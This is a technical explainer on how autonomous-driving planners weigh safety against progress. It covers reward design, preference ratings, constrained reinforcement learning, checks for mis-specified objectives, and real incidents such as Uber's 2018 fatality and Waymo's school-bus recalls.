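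### What developers have done since

Many developers now train a network by imitation and then refine it. The survey *Post-Training in End-to-End Autonomous Driving* (2026) calls this second stage post-training and says that many of its methods search for improvements close to the imitation-trained network. *CLEAR* (2026), for example, keeps the original network's plan and uses reinforcement learning to correct its path and speed.

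Other designs train a network to imitate human drivers and maximise a written reward at the same time, but *CoIRL-AD* (2025) notes that these aims can conflict. For example, if most recorded drivers pass 0.3 seconds behind pedestrians, imitation teaches the network to leave that gap even if the reward favours a second or more. *CoIRL-AD* trains two competing policies to reduce this problem. The conflict is still useful to engineers because it shows where human habits differ from the behaviour the reward favours.

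Reinforcement learning also takes a lot of computation, because it requires many attempts and each one needs simulated camera images. *OPTED* (2026) uses less. The network drives, an expert program labels what it should have done in the situations it reached, and the network trains again on those labels. The car learns to recover from its own errors, but it will also copy the expert's trade-offs.

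Waymo has moved away from replayed traffic. Waymo's *Demonstrably safe AI for autonomous driving* (2025) describes a driver, a simulator and a "Critic", which evaluates the driving and finds weaknesses. In August 2026, Waymo said that replaying recordings was insufficient because the recorded traffic doesn't react to the car, and that simulated traffic that does react makes reinforcement learning possible. Reactive traffic addresses the main weakness of the 2022 study, if the simulated people react as real ones do. *X-World 1.6* (2026), a developer's report on a simulator that generates camera images, states that its training process has run from start to finish. Its evidence from the road is that the company's own testers noticed better driving.

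Some researchers use very little human data. In self-play, many copies of a driving program learn by driving among one another. Cornelisse, Hunt and colleagues (2026), in *Human-like autonomy emerges from self-play and a pinch of human data*, warn that these programs can develop conventions that work among the copies but not with people. They added 30 minutes of human driving to a simple reward for reaching a destination safely, and the program coordinated with recorded human drivers it had not trained on. Comparable imitation methods use about 1,250 hours of data, 2,500 times as much. An engineer can watch 30 minutes of driving and remove every rolling stop, although such a small sample will contain few unusual encounters with pedestrians.

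### Asking people to rate the driving

People can also judge manoeuvres they would not perform themselves. If raters compare two trajectories, engineers can fit a cost function with the same formula as before, treating each preference as a choice between two options. The result reflects the driving people approve of when they watch, which may be safer than how they drive when they are in a hurry. But raters don't experience the delay or the danger, so they may give too little weight to both.

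In *WOD-E2E* (Xu, Lin and colleagues, 2025), a Waymo dataset of 4,021 rare driving situations, trained raters scored three trajectories in each validation scene from 0 to 10. They picked the three, including at least one they considered appropriate, from a small set of computer-generated candidates. Starting from 10, they took off 2 points for a problem with safety, legality or reaction time, and 1 point for unnecessary braking or inefficiency. They could take off more when several problems occurred together.

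These deductions are also weights. Under the written rules, a trajectory with one safety violation scores 8, the same as one that brakes unnecessarily and then hesitates. A serious collision would probably break several rules and score lower, but raters have little room on the scale to show that hitting someone is far worse than annoying a passenger.

A new trajectory gets its score from nearby rated trajectories. If the car starts at 6 m/s, the new trajectory earns the full score when, after three seconds, it is within about 3 m of a rated one along the road and 0.7 m to the side. A car that stops with its front 2 m onto a crosswalk can therefore score as highly as one that stops 1 m before the crosswalk. Trajectories far from any rated one still receive 4 points.

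Several teams have used the dataset. Poutine, which used the raters' score as its reward in reinforcement learning, reached 7.99. AutoVLA, rewarded for staying close to the recorded path, reached 7.56, and HMVLM, which used no reinforcement learning, reached 7.74. Xu and colleagues conclude that reinforcement learning works best when the reward matches the test. However, the teams also used different training data, and a system trained on the test's own measure should be expected to do well on it.

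Xu and colleagues do not report how often raters agreed. *Improving AEBS Validation Through Objective Intervention Classification Leveraging the Prediction Divergence Principle* (2025) provides a rough comparison. Three people rated cases in which emergency braking had activated, and all three gave identical ratings in just over two-thirds of them. The raters saw only overhead replays, which may have made agreement harder.

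Researchers often leave disagreements out of their data. *DriveJudge* (2026) uses pairs of trajectories that GPT-4 labelled and humans checked, and removes pairs without a clear preference, leaving 862. This makes the labels more reliable, but the removed pairs probably include the close decisions where designers most need to know how people weigh risk against delay. A study may also have few raters. *Safety-Oriented Trajectory Ranking from BEV Perception Outputs* (2026) surveyed 21 people and does not claim that they represent the public.

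Ratings can also measure the wrong quality. *DriveDPO* (2025) criticises an earlier system, TrajHF, for learning preferences about driving style without explicitly considering safety, and instead trains the network to prefer safer trajectories.

### Learning under several safety limits

Engineers can also let a car learn by trial and error while limiting the harm it may cause. *BAP-SRL* (Lian, Zhang and colleagues, January 2026) applies this method, called constrained reinforcement learning, to a busy intersection. The car maximises its reward while keeping the average cost for each type of road user below a limit. Each limit has a multiplier, λ, which rises during training whenever the car exceeds the limit.

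Limits can conflict. Braking for a cyclist protects the cyclist but may cause a tailgating car to hit the vehicle from behind. During training, the corrections for the two risks can cancel out, so the network learns neither. Lian and colleagues give each limit k a changing priority:

priority_k = 1 / (1 + e^(−x)), where x = 3Δ_k + ln λ_k + ρ_k

Here Δ_k measures the immediate danger, λ_k reflects how difficult it has been for the car to meet the limit, and ρ_k is a preference the researchers set by hand. They chose 0 for the cyclist, −1.5 for a vehicle alongside and −2 for a vehicle behind. With no immediate danger and λ at 1, the priorities are 0.50, 0.18 and 0.12. If Δ for the vehicle behind rises to 1, its priority rises to 0.73.

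The researchers tested this at one simulated signalised intersection. A cyclist running a red light might rush, yield, or slow down and then accelerate, while another vehicle followed 1 m behind the car and a third drove alongside. The comparison included TRPO and PPO, which have no separate safety limits, and several methods that do:

| Method | Any collision | Collision with the cyclist | Average jerk |
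|---|---|---|---|
| TRPO | 30.5% | 22.5% | 4.0 m/s³ |
| PPO | 44.0% | 36.0% | 4.0 m/s³ |
| CPO | 34.3% | 21.4% | 2.6 m/s³ |
| CUP | 34.3% | – | 4.2 m/s³ |
| PPO-Lagrangian | 23.0% | 16.0% | 3.3 m/s³ |
| PPO-Lagrangian with Min-Max | 26.3% | 11.1% | 3.4 m/s³ |
| PPO-Lagrangian with CRPO | 16.5% | 9.0% | 3.3 m/s³ |
| PPO-Lagrangian with GradS | 46.0% | 30.0% | 3.9 m/s³ |
| BAP-SRL | 9.0% | 2.0% | 4.7 m/s³ |

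BAP-SRL had the fewest collisions and the roughest ride. With about 100 test runs, some of its lead over CRPO could be luck, but its lead over most of the others is too large to be luck. Much of BAP-SRL's safety came from its hand-set preferences. When the researchers made them equal, the collision rate doubled to 18 percent and collisions with the cyclist rose to 9 percent.

One reason may be that the reward and costs measure the harm in a potential crash by how much the car's own speed would change. By the formula given earlier, hitting a 90 kg cyclist would change a 2,000 kg car's speed less than a tenth as much as hitting another 2,000 kg car. The designers had to supply the preference for the cyclist, which helps to correct this bias.

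The priorities also adapt only during training, and the car then drives with a fixed network. The simulator gave the car everyone's exact position, and the person at risk was a cyclist, not a pedestrian. A 2 percent collision rate is 40,000 times the illustrative risk budget, although the test was deliberately much harder than ordinary traffic.

### Bad habits in the data

Recordings of human driving include rolling stops, speeding and late yielding, and a network trained on them can copy these habits along with the skill. Once a car is finished, a habit is hard to trace to its source. The rolling stop that Bindley reported second-hand could have come from imitation, from penalizing delay too heavily, or from a simple error.

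Engineers can find speeding and rolling stops in recordings by comparing the car's speed with the speed limits and stop signs on a map, then delete those segments or correct the speeds. But where most people drive slightly over the limit, a strict filter deletes most of the data, including good examples of how to behave around pedestrians. Late yielding is harder to filter because someone has to decide how late is too late, which is the trade-off engineers were hoping to learn from the data.

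A filter also has to remove nearly all of the dangerous examples. Suppose drivers pass dangerously close to a pedestrian in 20 percent of recorded encounters and a filter removes 90 percent of those cases. About 2.4 percent of the remaining encounters are still dangerous. A fleet that copied them at that rate in 8 million encounters a week would make about 195,000 dangerous passes. At the earlier 5-in-100,000 chance of injury per pass, it would injure about ten people a week, compared with the four allowed in the illustrative budget.

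Developers therefore need safeguards after filtering. *DriveFoundry* (2026) describes a design in which hard constraints determine which actions the network may choose, and engineers use the network's failures to correct the training data. In Axios' *Waymo says there's no AI shortcut to self-driving* (2026), Waymo's Thirumalai warns that competitors' reliance on single end-to-end systems is risky because a car, unlike a chatbot, can't undo a mistake. Waymo has a commercial interest in that argument, but the argument is still a good reason to check a learned trajectory against separate rules before the car follows it.

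Human driving is a better guide to comfort and courtesy than to collision risk. Drivers notice at once when a passenger lurches or another driver honks, but they get little feedback when they accept a gap that is too small. Engineers can therefore use recordings of human driving to learn how smoothly a car should brake, but they should set the limit on collision risk themselves.

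## Checking an objective for wrong trade-offs

An objective is mis-specified if it trades safety for progress, comfort or legality at a rate its designers or the public would reject. Engineers can often discover this without a road test by scoring a few imagined trips with the objective and asking whether people would rank the trips in the same order. *Reward (Mis)design for Autonomous Driving* (Knox, Allievi and colleagues, 2021) sets out eight checks of this kind and applies them to 19 published works on training cars by reinforcement learning. The checks work equally well on objectives written as costs rather than rewards.

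| Check | Sign of trouble | Example at a crosswalk |
|---|---|---|
| Unsafe reward shaping | Points for a way of driving instead of its results | A bonus for staying in the centre of the lane discourages moving away from a pedestrian |
| Preference order | The worse of two trips scores higher | Hitting the pedestrian scores more than stopping |
| Indifference point | Driving scores as well as staying parked at a crash risk people would reject | The car sets off although one trip in ten ends in a crash |
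| Loopholes | The car can earn points by defeating the purpose of a rule | It rolls back and forth to collect a progress bonus again and again |
| Missing attributes | The score leaves out something that matters | Making a pedestrian jump back costs nothing |
| Redundant attributes | Two terms count the same outcome | Penalties for hard braking and for discomfort both count one emergency stop |
| Trial-and-error design | Engineers adjust the score until the car drives well in one setting | Weights tuned at a quiet crosswalk go into use at a crowded one |
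| Incomplete description | Details such as the length of a time step are missing | Nobody can tell how many points a three-second wait costs |

An objective that fails any of the first four checks has a fault. Failing any of the other four is a warning that calls for a closer look. In the works that Knox and colleagues reviewed, all eight research teams that explained their process had used trial and error, adjusting the reward until the car drove acceptably.

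### Rewarding the method instead of the result

Reward shaping gives software extra points for behaviour that should help it succeed, so that it gets feedback before the end of a trip. Of the 19 works, 13 clearly did this, for example by rewarding cars for steering straight or overtaking, or by penalising them for changing lanes. These are reasonable habits on most roads, but a penalty for changing lanes also discourages a car from giving more room to anyone behaving unpredictably.

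Engineers can shape a reward without changing which driving is best. Muslimani, Johnstonbaugh and colleagues (2025), in *Towards Improving Reward Design in RL*, give the standard formula:

r′ = r + γΦ(s′) − Φ(s)

Here r is the true reward, s and s′ are the situations before and after a step, and Φ is a number the designers assign to each situation. The discount factor γ gives less weight to later rewards. Suppose γ is 1 and Φ is minus the remaining distance in metres. The car gains a point for each metre it moves towards its destination and loses a point for each metre it moves away, so driving in a circle earns nothing. Φ must also have the same value however a trip ends. Otherwise, a crash near the destination would earn more than a crash further away.

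Reward shaping is still common. *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning-Based Motion Planning for Autonomous Driving* (2025) warns that combining a bonus for keeping to the lane centre with safety rewards can make a car crawl behind slower vehicles. *A Comprehensive Review of Reinforcement Learning for Autonomous Driving* (2025) lists a small reward for every time step without a collision, which a parked car would also receive.

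*What Emerges and What Breaks in Self-Play Driving* (Sisask, Tampuu and Matiisen, 2026) describes a loophole in a penalty for running red lights. The researchers trained a driving program on a map of Tartu, Estonia, and penalised it for crossing the stop line at a red light. The line covered only the lane entering the intersection, so the program sometimes drove around it through the oncoming lane. The researchers inspected 110 red-light violations in a test simulator and attributed about 16 percent to this detour. Most of the others occurred because the simulator defined a violation differently. The researchers suggest also penalising the car for driving through the intersection while the light is red.

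Knox and colleagues recommend comparing the score of a suspicious trip with the score of the same trip without the bad behaviour. If the bad version scores higher, the objective probably has a loophole.

### A crash or a parked car

To check whether objectives rank outcomes correctly, Knox and colleagues compared a car that stays parked with one that drives well until it crashes halfway to its destination. They could estimate both scores for nine of the works, and in seven of those the car that crashed scored higher.

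One of the seven papers trained a car to drive through a roundabout. The car earned 5 points every tenth of a second at 5 m/s and lost 10 points for a collision, so two tenths of a second of driving made up for the penalty. A trip that ended in a crash scored about 600, while staying parked scored −50. A crash also ended the trip, so the car lost the points it could have earned on the rest of the route. That loss was a much bigger deterrent than the penalty, but it shrank as the car approached its destination.

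These scores depend on assumed speeds and trip lengths, and one of the seven works was about a racing game, where crashing is less serious. Even so, the gap between 600 and −50 is too large for small changes in the assumptions to reverse the order.

Some later rewards fail the same check. *Enhance Sample Efficiency and Robustness of End-to-end Urban Autonomous Driving* (2022) subtracts 200 points for a collision and adds the car's speed in m/s at every step. At 6 m/s and ten steps a second, the speed reward offsets the collision penalty in about 3.4 seconds. *Efficient and Generalized end-to-end Autonomous Driving System with Latent Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2024) keeps the 200-point collision penalty but adds another 200-point penalty when the time to collision is too short, which should make the car more cautious.

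Muslimani and colleagues turn the comparison into a score between −1 and 1, called the Trajectory Alignment Coefficient. If there are no ties, they take the number of pairs that a person ranks in the same order as the reward does, subtract the number ranked differently, and divide the result by the total number of pairs. In their driving example, the reward is 10 for success, 0 for staying parked and −50 for a crash. A gamble with a 90 percent chance of success and a 10 percent chance of a crash has an expected reward of 0.9 × 10 − 0.1 × 50 = 4, so it ranks above staying parked. If a person would rather stay parked than take the gamble but ranks the other five pairs as the reward does, the coefficient is (5 − 1) / 6 ≈ 0.67.

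This value looks respectable even though the reward favours a 10 percent chance of crashing. In a study of 11 reinforcement learning practitioners, access to the coefficient led them to choose working rewards 41 percent more often. The study used a simple simulated task unrelated to driving. For a car, engineers should look at each disagreement as well as the total.

### Working out the indifference point

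Putting the crash below staying parked is only a start, because the penalty may still be far too small. At the indifference point, the probability p of a successful trip satisfies

G(parked) = p × G(success) + (1 − p) × G(crash)

where G is the total score for a trip. Suppose success scores 100, a crash scores −1,000 and staying parked scores 0. Then 100p = 1,000(1 − p), so p is 10/11. A planner that maximises this score would rather drive than stay parked as long as it crashes on fewer than one trip in eleven.

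Knox and colleagues convert this into a distance. For every trip that ends in a crash, the car completes p / (1 − p) successful ones, and the crash happens halfway through its own trip:

km per collision = (p / (1 − p) + 0.5) × trip length

With 10 km trips, this gives (10 + 0.5) × 10 = 105 km per collision. For the objective to require 800,000 km per collision, p / (1 − p) has to be about 80,000, which means a crash penalty near 8 million. The illustrative risk budget allows one pedestrian injury per million miles (1.6 million km), which would require a penalty of about 16 million for hitting a pedestrian.

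Only two of the nine works ranked the crash below staying parked, and their indifference points were about 0.11 and 1.02 km per collision. The second work's reward, the strictest of the nine, would still favour driving over staying parked for a car that crashed 2,000 times as often as a drunk 16- to 17-year-old in the United States. The drunk driver's crash rate is a rough estimate, but no plausible correction would make up a factor of 2,000.

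More recent rewards do little better on this test. *Risk-Aware Reinforcement Learning for Autonomous Driving* (2025) trains a car to cross intersections, and *Building reliable sim driving agents by scaling self-play* (2025) trains many simulated cars together. *Ethics-Aware Safe Reinforcement Learning for Rare-Event Risk Control in Interactive Urban Driving* uses separate penalties for hitting vehicles and pedestrians. The table below leaves out points added or subtracted at every step and counts staying parked as zero.

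| Reward | Success | Crash | Crash rate at the indifference point |
|---|---|---|---|
| *Building reliable sim driving agents by scaling self-play* | 1 | −0.75 | 57% of trips |
| *Ethics-Aware Safe Reinforcement Learning*, hitting a pedestrian | 25 | −15 | 63% of trips |
| *Risk-Aware Reinforcement Learning for Autonomous Driving* | 100 | −50 | 67% of trips |
| Sisask and colleagues, crash at 6 m/s after four of eight waypoints | 2 | −0.6 | 77% of trips |

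In the first of these, a car can also continue after a collision. One that crashes once and still arrives scores 0.25, more than if it had stayed parked. The ethics-aware reward deducts the same 15 points for leaving the road as for hitting a pedestrian. Safe reinforcement learning usually limits risk separately from the reward, so a car trained with this reward may be more cautious than the reward alone would make it.

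A poor indifference point doesn't prove that a car will drive badly. Sisask and colleagues based their reward on that of Gigaflow, an earlier program that reportedly drove more than 3 million simulated kilometres between incidents. If a car can avoid crashing without losing much time, even a small penalty for crashing is enough to make it do so. The size of the penalty matters more when safety and progress conflict, as they do at a crowded crosswalk.

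Engineers should also find the indifference point for individual decisions. In the running example, slowing to 2 m/s adds 3 seconds to the trip. If the 8-million-point objective also subtracts 1 point per second of delay, the planner goes ahead without slowing when the collision probability is below about 3.7 in 10 million, which meets the illustrative budget. Raising the delay penalty to 10 points per second increases the accepted risk to 37 in 10 million. A trip that arrives on time still scores 100, so comparing it with staying parked would not reveal the change.

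### Outcomes the score leaves out

A reward may have a large enough crash penalty and still omit important differences between outcomes. *A Review of Reward Functions for Reinforcement Learning* (2024) notes that rewards which penalise only collisions score a near miss the same as careful driving. *Balancing Progress and Safety* (2025) adds terms for risk, and in dense simulated traffic its full reward reduced the share of runs with a collision from 61.9 to 38.8 percent.

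Objectives also often leave out the severity of a collision. *Beyond Policy Support* (2026) scores any 3.2-second stretch of driving −5 if it includes a collision or takes the car more than half a metre off the road. Hitting a pedestrian at 12 m/s therefore scores the same as bumping a parked car at 1 m/s. *CRAFT* (2026) makes the penalty larger for faster impacts. It also penalises a car for moving too slowly only when the path ahead is clear, so the car doesn't lose points for waiting behind an obstacle.

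### Do large penalties teach a car to stay parked?

Some designers keep crash penalties low because untrained software crashes often. If the penalty is severe, the software may learn that staying still is its best option and never get enough practice to improve. The 2022 paper with the 200-point penalty similarly warns that an excessive penalty can make a car wait until time runs out.

*DriveMind* (2025) describes rewards that led cars to drive at close to zero speed. Those rewards penalised collisions and gave nothing for progress, so staying still was the best strategy. This is a reason to add a reward for progress, but it is little evidence about whether a large crash penalty would prevent learning once that reward is included. *DriveMind* also reports overly conservative driving under a richer reward with large safety penalties, which is better evidence for the objection to large crash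 penalties.

Knox and colleagues reply that designers should keep the true objective fixed and vary only a temporary training aid. For example, training could start with a small crash penalty that rises to its true value as the driving improves. Suppose that early in training the software crashes on one trip in 100. If a successful trip earns 100 points and a crash loses 8 million, the average trip scores about −80,000, so parking is better. With a temporary penalty of 1,000, the average is 0.99 × 100 − 0.01 × 1,000 = 89, so the software keeps practising. Once it crashes on only one trip in 100,000, the average under the full penalty is about 20, and driving is better than parking.

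Designers could also start with software that already drives fairly well, perhaps trained by imitation learning. The reply is convincing in principle because the temporary penalty no longer affects the objective once training ends. But Knox and colleagues left it to later researchers to show that cars can learn this way in practice.

*DriveVLM-RL* (2026) suggests that a car may not always need a crash penalty to learn to drive safely. Its car reportedly did so with the penalty set to zero, because other parts of the reward guided it away from danger. Since safety then depends on those other parts, engineers need to check them as carefully as they would a crash penalty.

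### Probing a planner with no weights to read

Some learning methods produce weights that engineers can read. In a racing game, *The Trajectory Alignment Coefficient in Two Acts* (2026) learned a collision weight of 2.4 from people's preferences, compared with a default of 0.5. The eight checks work on rewards with readable weights, but engineers have to test behaviour instead when a network turns sensor data directly into a trajectory.

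One way to check for a wrong trade-off is to give the planner two scenarios that differ in a single factor. For such tests, *Constrained Co-evolutionary Metamorphic Differential Testing for Autonomous Systems with an Interpretability Approach* (2025) includes the rule that the car should slow down if a pedestrian is added in front of it. At a crosswalk, engineers could change only the number of vehicles queued behind the car. If the car then passes closer to the pedestrian, it is putting the pedestrian at more risk to save other people time.

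Sisask and colleagues used paired scenarios to test whether stop lines affected their program's driving. Two cars approached a junction on a collision course, one of them from a side road with a stop line. Hiding the line changed the cars' yielding in only one of 63 scenarios, so the program was probably not using it. The reward also had no term for yielding to pedestrians. In a separate test, the researchers took 64 crosswalk scenarios with a waiting pedestrian and made the pedestrian walk instead. The car stopped for 39 percent of the waiting pedestrians. When the pedestrian walked, it stopped in 14 percent of cases, passed behind in 71 percent and drove across in front in 15 percent.

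Luo, Sun and colleagues (2026), in *ExceptionDrive*, edited hazards into photographs of real streets to make 3,181 pairs of original and edited images. Depending on the planner, the planned path entered the hazard area in 78 to 92 percent of the edited scenes. The test used only one plan per scene, so it can't show whether the car would have braked in a later plan. Editing can also change more than intended. In *AutoMT* (2025), an image editor removed trees while adding pedestrians, and a planner might respond to either change. A simulator gives engineers better control over what changes, although its images may be less realistic.

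A second method is to find the risk at which the car switches from going to waiting. If the car has a separate predictor, engineers can replace its output with a chosen probability that the pedestrian will cross and leave everything else unchanged. The range from 0.1 to 100 percent spans about ten doublings. If the car switches only once in that range, engineers can locate the switch to within a factor of two in four tests, each of which halves the number of doublings left to search.

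Suppose the car in the running example holds its speed when the crossing probability is 20 percent or less and slows down when it is higher. With the earlier failure rate of 5 in a million, the car accepts a collision risk of up to 0.2 × 0.000005, or 1 in a million, which is twice the illustrative budget. If slowing down would add 3 seconds, its objective gives a collision the same weight as 3 million seconds of delay. Engineers can repeat the search with a longer delay to see whether the car accepts more risk.

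An end-to-end network may have no crossing probability for engineers to replace. They can instead move the pedestrian closer to the kerb or change the pedestrian's walking speed, and use recordings to estimate how often people in each situation cross. *CounterScene* (2026) gradually reduces the time margin between a car and another road user to create dangerous scenarios. A similar method could shorten the time between a pedestrian's arrival and the car's until the car waits.

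Bontempi (2025), in *Ethics2vec*, infers the balance from a record of when a car brakes and when braking was necessary. His formula is

L_FP / L_FN = (dTPR / dFPR) × (P_P / P_N)

L_FP is the loss from braking unnecessarily, and L_FN is the loss from failing to brake for someone who crosses. P_P is the share of people who cross, and P_N is the share who wait. The derivative compares how quickly correct and unnecessary braking would increase if the car became slightly more cautious.

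Suppose 1,000 of 10,000 people cross. A small increase in caution would make the car brake for 90 more of the people who wait and, on average, 0.9 more of those who cross. The derivative is (0.9 / 1,000) / (90 / 9,000) = 0.09, and the ratio of losses is 0.09 × 1,000 / 9,000 = 0.01. The car therefore treats one missed crossing as being as bad as 100 unnecessary stops. Bontempi recovered such ratios for 20 simulated decision-makers, but the method assumes that the car's decisions are the best possible ones for its own objective. If the car failed to notice someone, the result would wrongly be read as a tolerance of risk, as it would be with a human driver.

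### Faults these checks can miss

These checks can't establish how much risk is acceptable. Engineers can calculate that an objective allows one collision per 105 km, but they need a separate standard to judge whether that is too many. The checks also won't reveal a missing term unless someone thinks to look for it. A team that never considers blind pedestrians won't notice that its objective doesn't account for whether they can hear the car.

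Checking the objective also can't reveal errors in the predicted probabilities, which can make even a planner with a sound objective take too much risk. The search for a switching point has a similar weakness because it relies on an estimated rate of failing to stop, which engineers can't easily confirm by counting crashes when the budget allows so few.

Results also depend on which scenarios engineers choose. In *Generating Safety-Critical Driving Scenarios from Role-Typed Signal Temporal Logic Specifications* (2026), changing one constant in the program that generated the scenarios raised one learned planner's failure rate from 13 to 42 percent, but another planner's only from 8 to 11 percent. A network may behave sensibly in every tested scenario and still behave badly in an untested one that falls between them.

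Engineers can test their probes on cars with known faults. *'Put the Car on the Stand'* (2023) trained "standard", "impatient" and "pathological" cars for an intersection, each with its own reward, to support investigations of their decisions. A probe that can't distinguish the impatient car from the standard one is unlikely to find a subtler fault in a commercial planner.

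## What wrong trade-offs have done on real streets

After a crash or a near miss, asking what the car would have done with perfect information can help investigators find the cause. If the car would have waited had it correctly predicted that a pedestrian would keep walking, the fault lies in perception or prediction, but if it would have gone anyway, the fault lies in the objective. Mistakes by the remote employees who assist some cars can also be the cause. To tell these causes apart, investigators need a record of what the software detected and predicted. Companies rarely publish one, so several of the diagnoses below depend on a company's own account.

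### Going when the car should have waited

In March 2018, an Uber test car in Tempe, Arizona, killed Elaine Herzberg as she walked her bicycle across a road at night, away from any crosswalk. The US National Transportation Safety Board found that the car had detected her 5.6 seconds before the impact. But the software kept changing its classification of her between vehicle, bicycle and unknown object, and it discarded her earlier positions each time. It therefore failed to predict that she was crossing. Uber had also not programmed it to expect pedestrians outside crosswalks.

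Uber made this worse by deliberately delaying emergency braking to avoid reacting to false alarms. When the software detected an emergency, it waited one second while it checked the hazard. The delay began 1.2 seconds before the impact, with the car moving at 43 mph (19 m/s), and when it ended the car could no longer avoid her. If the car had braked immediately at 7 m/s², the maximum Uber's software allowed, it would have hit her at about 7 m/s instead of 17 m/s, ignoring any delay in the brakes. It would also have reached her more than half a second later, which might have given her time to get clear.

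The NTSB's evidence makes it nearly certain that perception, prediction and the trade-off all contributed. The board named as the probable cause the inattention of the test driver, who had been looking at her phone. Uber relied on her to do the emergency braking that its software suppressed.

Tesla's rolling stops were also a deliberate trade-off, which nobody disputes. In early 2022, the company recalled almost 54,000 cars because their driver-assistance software, which a human has to supervise, could take them through all-way stops at up to 5.6 mph (2.5 m/s) without stopping. The software did this only on slow roads when it detected no pedestrians, cyclists or moving cars nearby. Tesla knew of no resulting crashes. At 2.5 m/s, a car that brakes hard after a 0.2-second delay stops in about 1 m, so the added risk may have been small where the sensors had a clear view. Many human drivers roll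 through stops too. But the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), the US road safety regulator, objected that failing to stop could raise the risk of a crash, and Tesla switched the feature off.

It is harder to diagnose why some of Waymo's cars did not stop for Geoffrey Fowler, a Washington Post reporter who tested them at a marked crosswalk on his street in San Francisco. *Waymo Robotaxis Often Fail to Stop for Pedestrians* (Ionescu, 2024) summarises his account. He would step onto the crosswalk, look at the approaching car and wait to see whether it stopped. In one week he recorded more than a dozen cars that did not.

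The cars' failure to yield to Fowler seems more likely to have come from a wrong trade-off between traffic law and progress than from a wrong prediction, but only Waymo's records could confirm this. Waymo told Fowler that its software tries to predict whether a pedestrian will really cross, which suggests a prediction error, but Fowler did wait, so a prediction that he would wait was correct. He was already on the crosswalk and had the right of way, so an objective that gave enough weight to yielding would have stopped the car whatever he was likely to do next. One man's crossings on one street are weak evidence of how often the cars failed to yield elsewhere.

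In August 2026, a Waymo car in Denver stopped for what the company said was a pedestrian waiting at the kerb. A driver behind it ran into a second car and pushed that car into the Waymo. Westword's *Self-driving Waymo involved in crash in Denver, police say not at fault* reports that both drivers accused the Waymo of stopping for no reason. State law required the car to yield even though the crosswalk was unmarked, and police cited the driver who had been following too closely. Nobody was seriously hurt. Stopping was probably the right trade-off, although driving past the pedestrian would have avoided the crash.

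### Waymo and the school buses

American drivers have to stop for a school bus with flashing red lights and an extended stop sign, because children may be crossing. In autumn 2025, Waymo's cars repeatedly drove past such buses. NHTSA opened an investigation after a media report of one case. In that case, according to NHTSA's *Information Request ID PE25013-1* (2025), the car came out of a side street, passed in front of the bus near students who were getting off, and turned left around it.

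In December 2025, Waymo recalled the software in 3,067 cars because it made the wrong trade-off around school buses. According to Waymo's explanation in NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E084* (2025), the cars were designed to avoid holding up "priority vehicles", which include school buses. A car that had stopped for a school bus sometimes calculated that it was blocking the bus or another priority vehicle, and drove on to clear the road. Waymo said the corrected software no longer treats "moving to avoid impeding vehicles" as more important than staying stopped for a school bus.

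The software already had this priority, but it caused trouble only after a release dated 20 August changed how the software predicted other road users' intentions. Suppose, with invented numbers, that passing a stopped bus carries a penalty of 30 points and holding up a priority vehicle carries one of 50. If the software estimates a 10 percent chance that it is holding one up, the expected penalty for staying still is 5 points, and the car waits. If a new predictor raises that estimate to 70 percent, the expected penalty becomes 35 points, and the car passes the bus. The weights were already wrong before the release, but the error didn't show while the estimates were low.

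Engineers could test for such a fault by setting the estimate to 100 percent and checking whether the car still waits for the bus. They would need to do this even when changing only the predictor.

Waymo identified the fault in October and updated its cars between 5 and 17 November. It knew of 12 related citations and no collisions. Before deciding on a recall, its safety board also looked at how often human drivers pass school buses illegally. According to Axios' *Waymo agrees to software recall to fix illegal school bus passing* (2025), the company believed the update had made its cars better than human drivers in these situations, and it refused a request from authorities in Texas to suspend service in school districts. That comparison sets a low bar, because a careful and competent driver doesn't pass a school bus while its stop arm is out.

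The school district in Austin, Texas, had recorded 19 violations by Waymo taxis passing school buses. Transport Topics' *3,000 Waymo Taxis Recalled After School Bus Passing Problems* quotes the district's lawyer as writing that five of them came after Waymo's letter of 5 November, which assured the district that updates were in place. In one, a student was still in the road. Some of the cars in those five violations may not have had the update, because Waymo finished installing it 12 days after the letter.

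On 12 January 2026, a Waymo car in Austin stopped for a school bus and then passed it. The NTSB found that the car had sent a question to a remote assistant in Michigan: "is this a school bus with active signals?" The assistant answered "No", although the bus still had its stop arms out, and the car drove on. Six vehicles, including the Waymo, passed the bus, at least one of them before the assistant replied. Land Line's *Waymo investigated after hitting pedestrian, passing school bus* (2026) reports that the Waymo was the first vehicle to stop and that the weather was clear.

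A person clearly made a mistake here, but the design let that mistake strongly affect what the car did. Suppose the car's own sensors put the chance of active signals at 80 percent and assistants answer correctly 98 percent of the time. After a "No", Bayes' rule gives a probability of (0.8 × 0.02) / (0.8 × 0.02 + 0.2 × 0.98), or about 7.5 percent, that the signals are on. Few people would take that risk around children to save a minute. A safer design would ask a second assistant, or keep the car still for as long as its cameras detected an extended stop arm.

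Another Waymo car passed a school bus in Austin on 25 March, according to Audacy's *NTSB investigating another event involving Waymo vehicle illegally passing Austin school bus*. In November 2026, NHTSA opened a query into whether the recall had worked. The Straits Times' *US opens probe into Waymo vehicles over school bus safety violations* reports that the query covers 2,895 cars and that most of the incidents happened after Waymo finished the update. Waymo replied that it had made significant improvements and received no citations since March.

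Waymo's explanation of the original fault is believable because it is specific and fits the timing of the release. But it probably didn't fully explain why the company's cars passed school buses, since the January case had a different immediate cause and others may have too. NHTSA is still trying to "identify the causes of the conditions leading to the post-remedy reports", according to Engadget's *NHTSA investigates if Waymo robotaxis are still running school bus stop signs*.

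### Closed lanes and a hidden police officer

Waymo also named its cars' priorities as a possible cause when it recalled 3,871 of them in June 2026. The fault appeared on freeways, but a car can make the same kind of error at an intersection. According to NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E035* (2026), the cars might drive into construction zones at speed, either because they were "inappropriately prioritizing the avoidance of other freeway hazards" or because the software had not recognised the zone.

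Waymo joined the two reasons with "and/or", so the cause is unclear. In April, six cars in Phoenix drove past signs closing a ramp because they failed to recognise the signs. On 18 May, seven cars in the San Francisco Bay Area drove between the cones that marked a closed lane, and Waymo gave both explanations for these incidents. In the amended filing that NHTSA received in July, Waymo said its new software would recognise construction zones better and also "more appropriately prioritize construction zones over other freeway hazards". Waymo would have had little reason to change the priorities if recognition had been the only problem, so a wrong trade-off probably contributed.

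Waymo did not identify the other hazards. The closed lane may have scored well because it was empty. An objective that penalises passing close to moving cars much more than driving between cones would favour such a lane. Passenger Elliot Slade said that lanes were merging and cars were "all over the place" when his Waymo sped up into a construction zone, according to CBS News' *Waymo recalls thousands of robotaxis after some vehicles entered freeway construction zones*. His account fits this explanation but does not prove it. Seven cars made the error in one day. Unlike human drivers, the cars in a fleet all run the same software, so a bad priority can cause the same mistake wherever the same situation arises.

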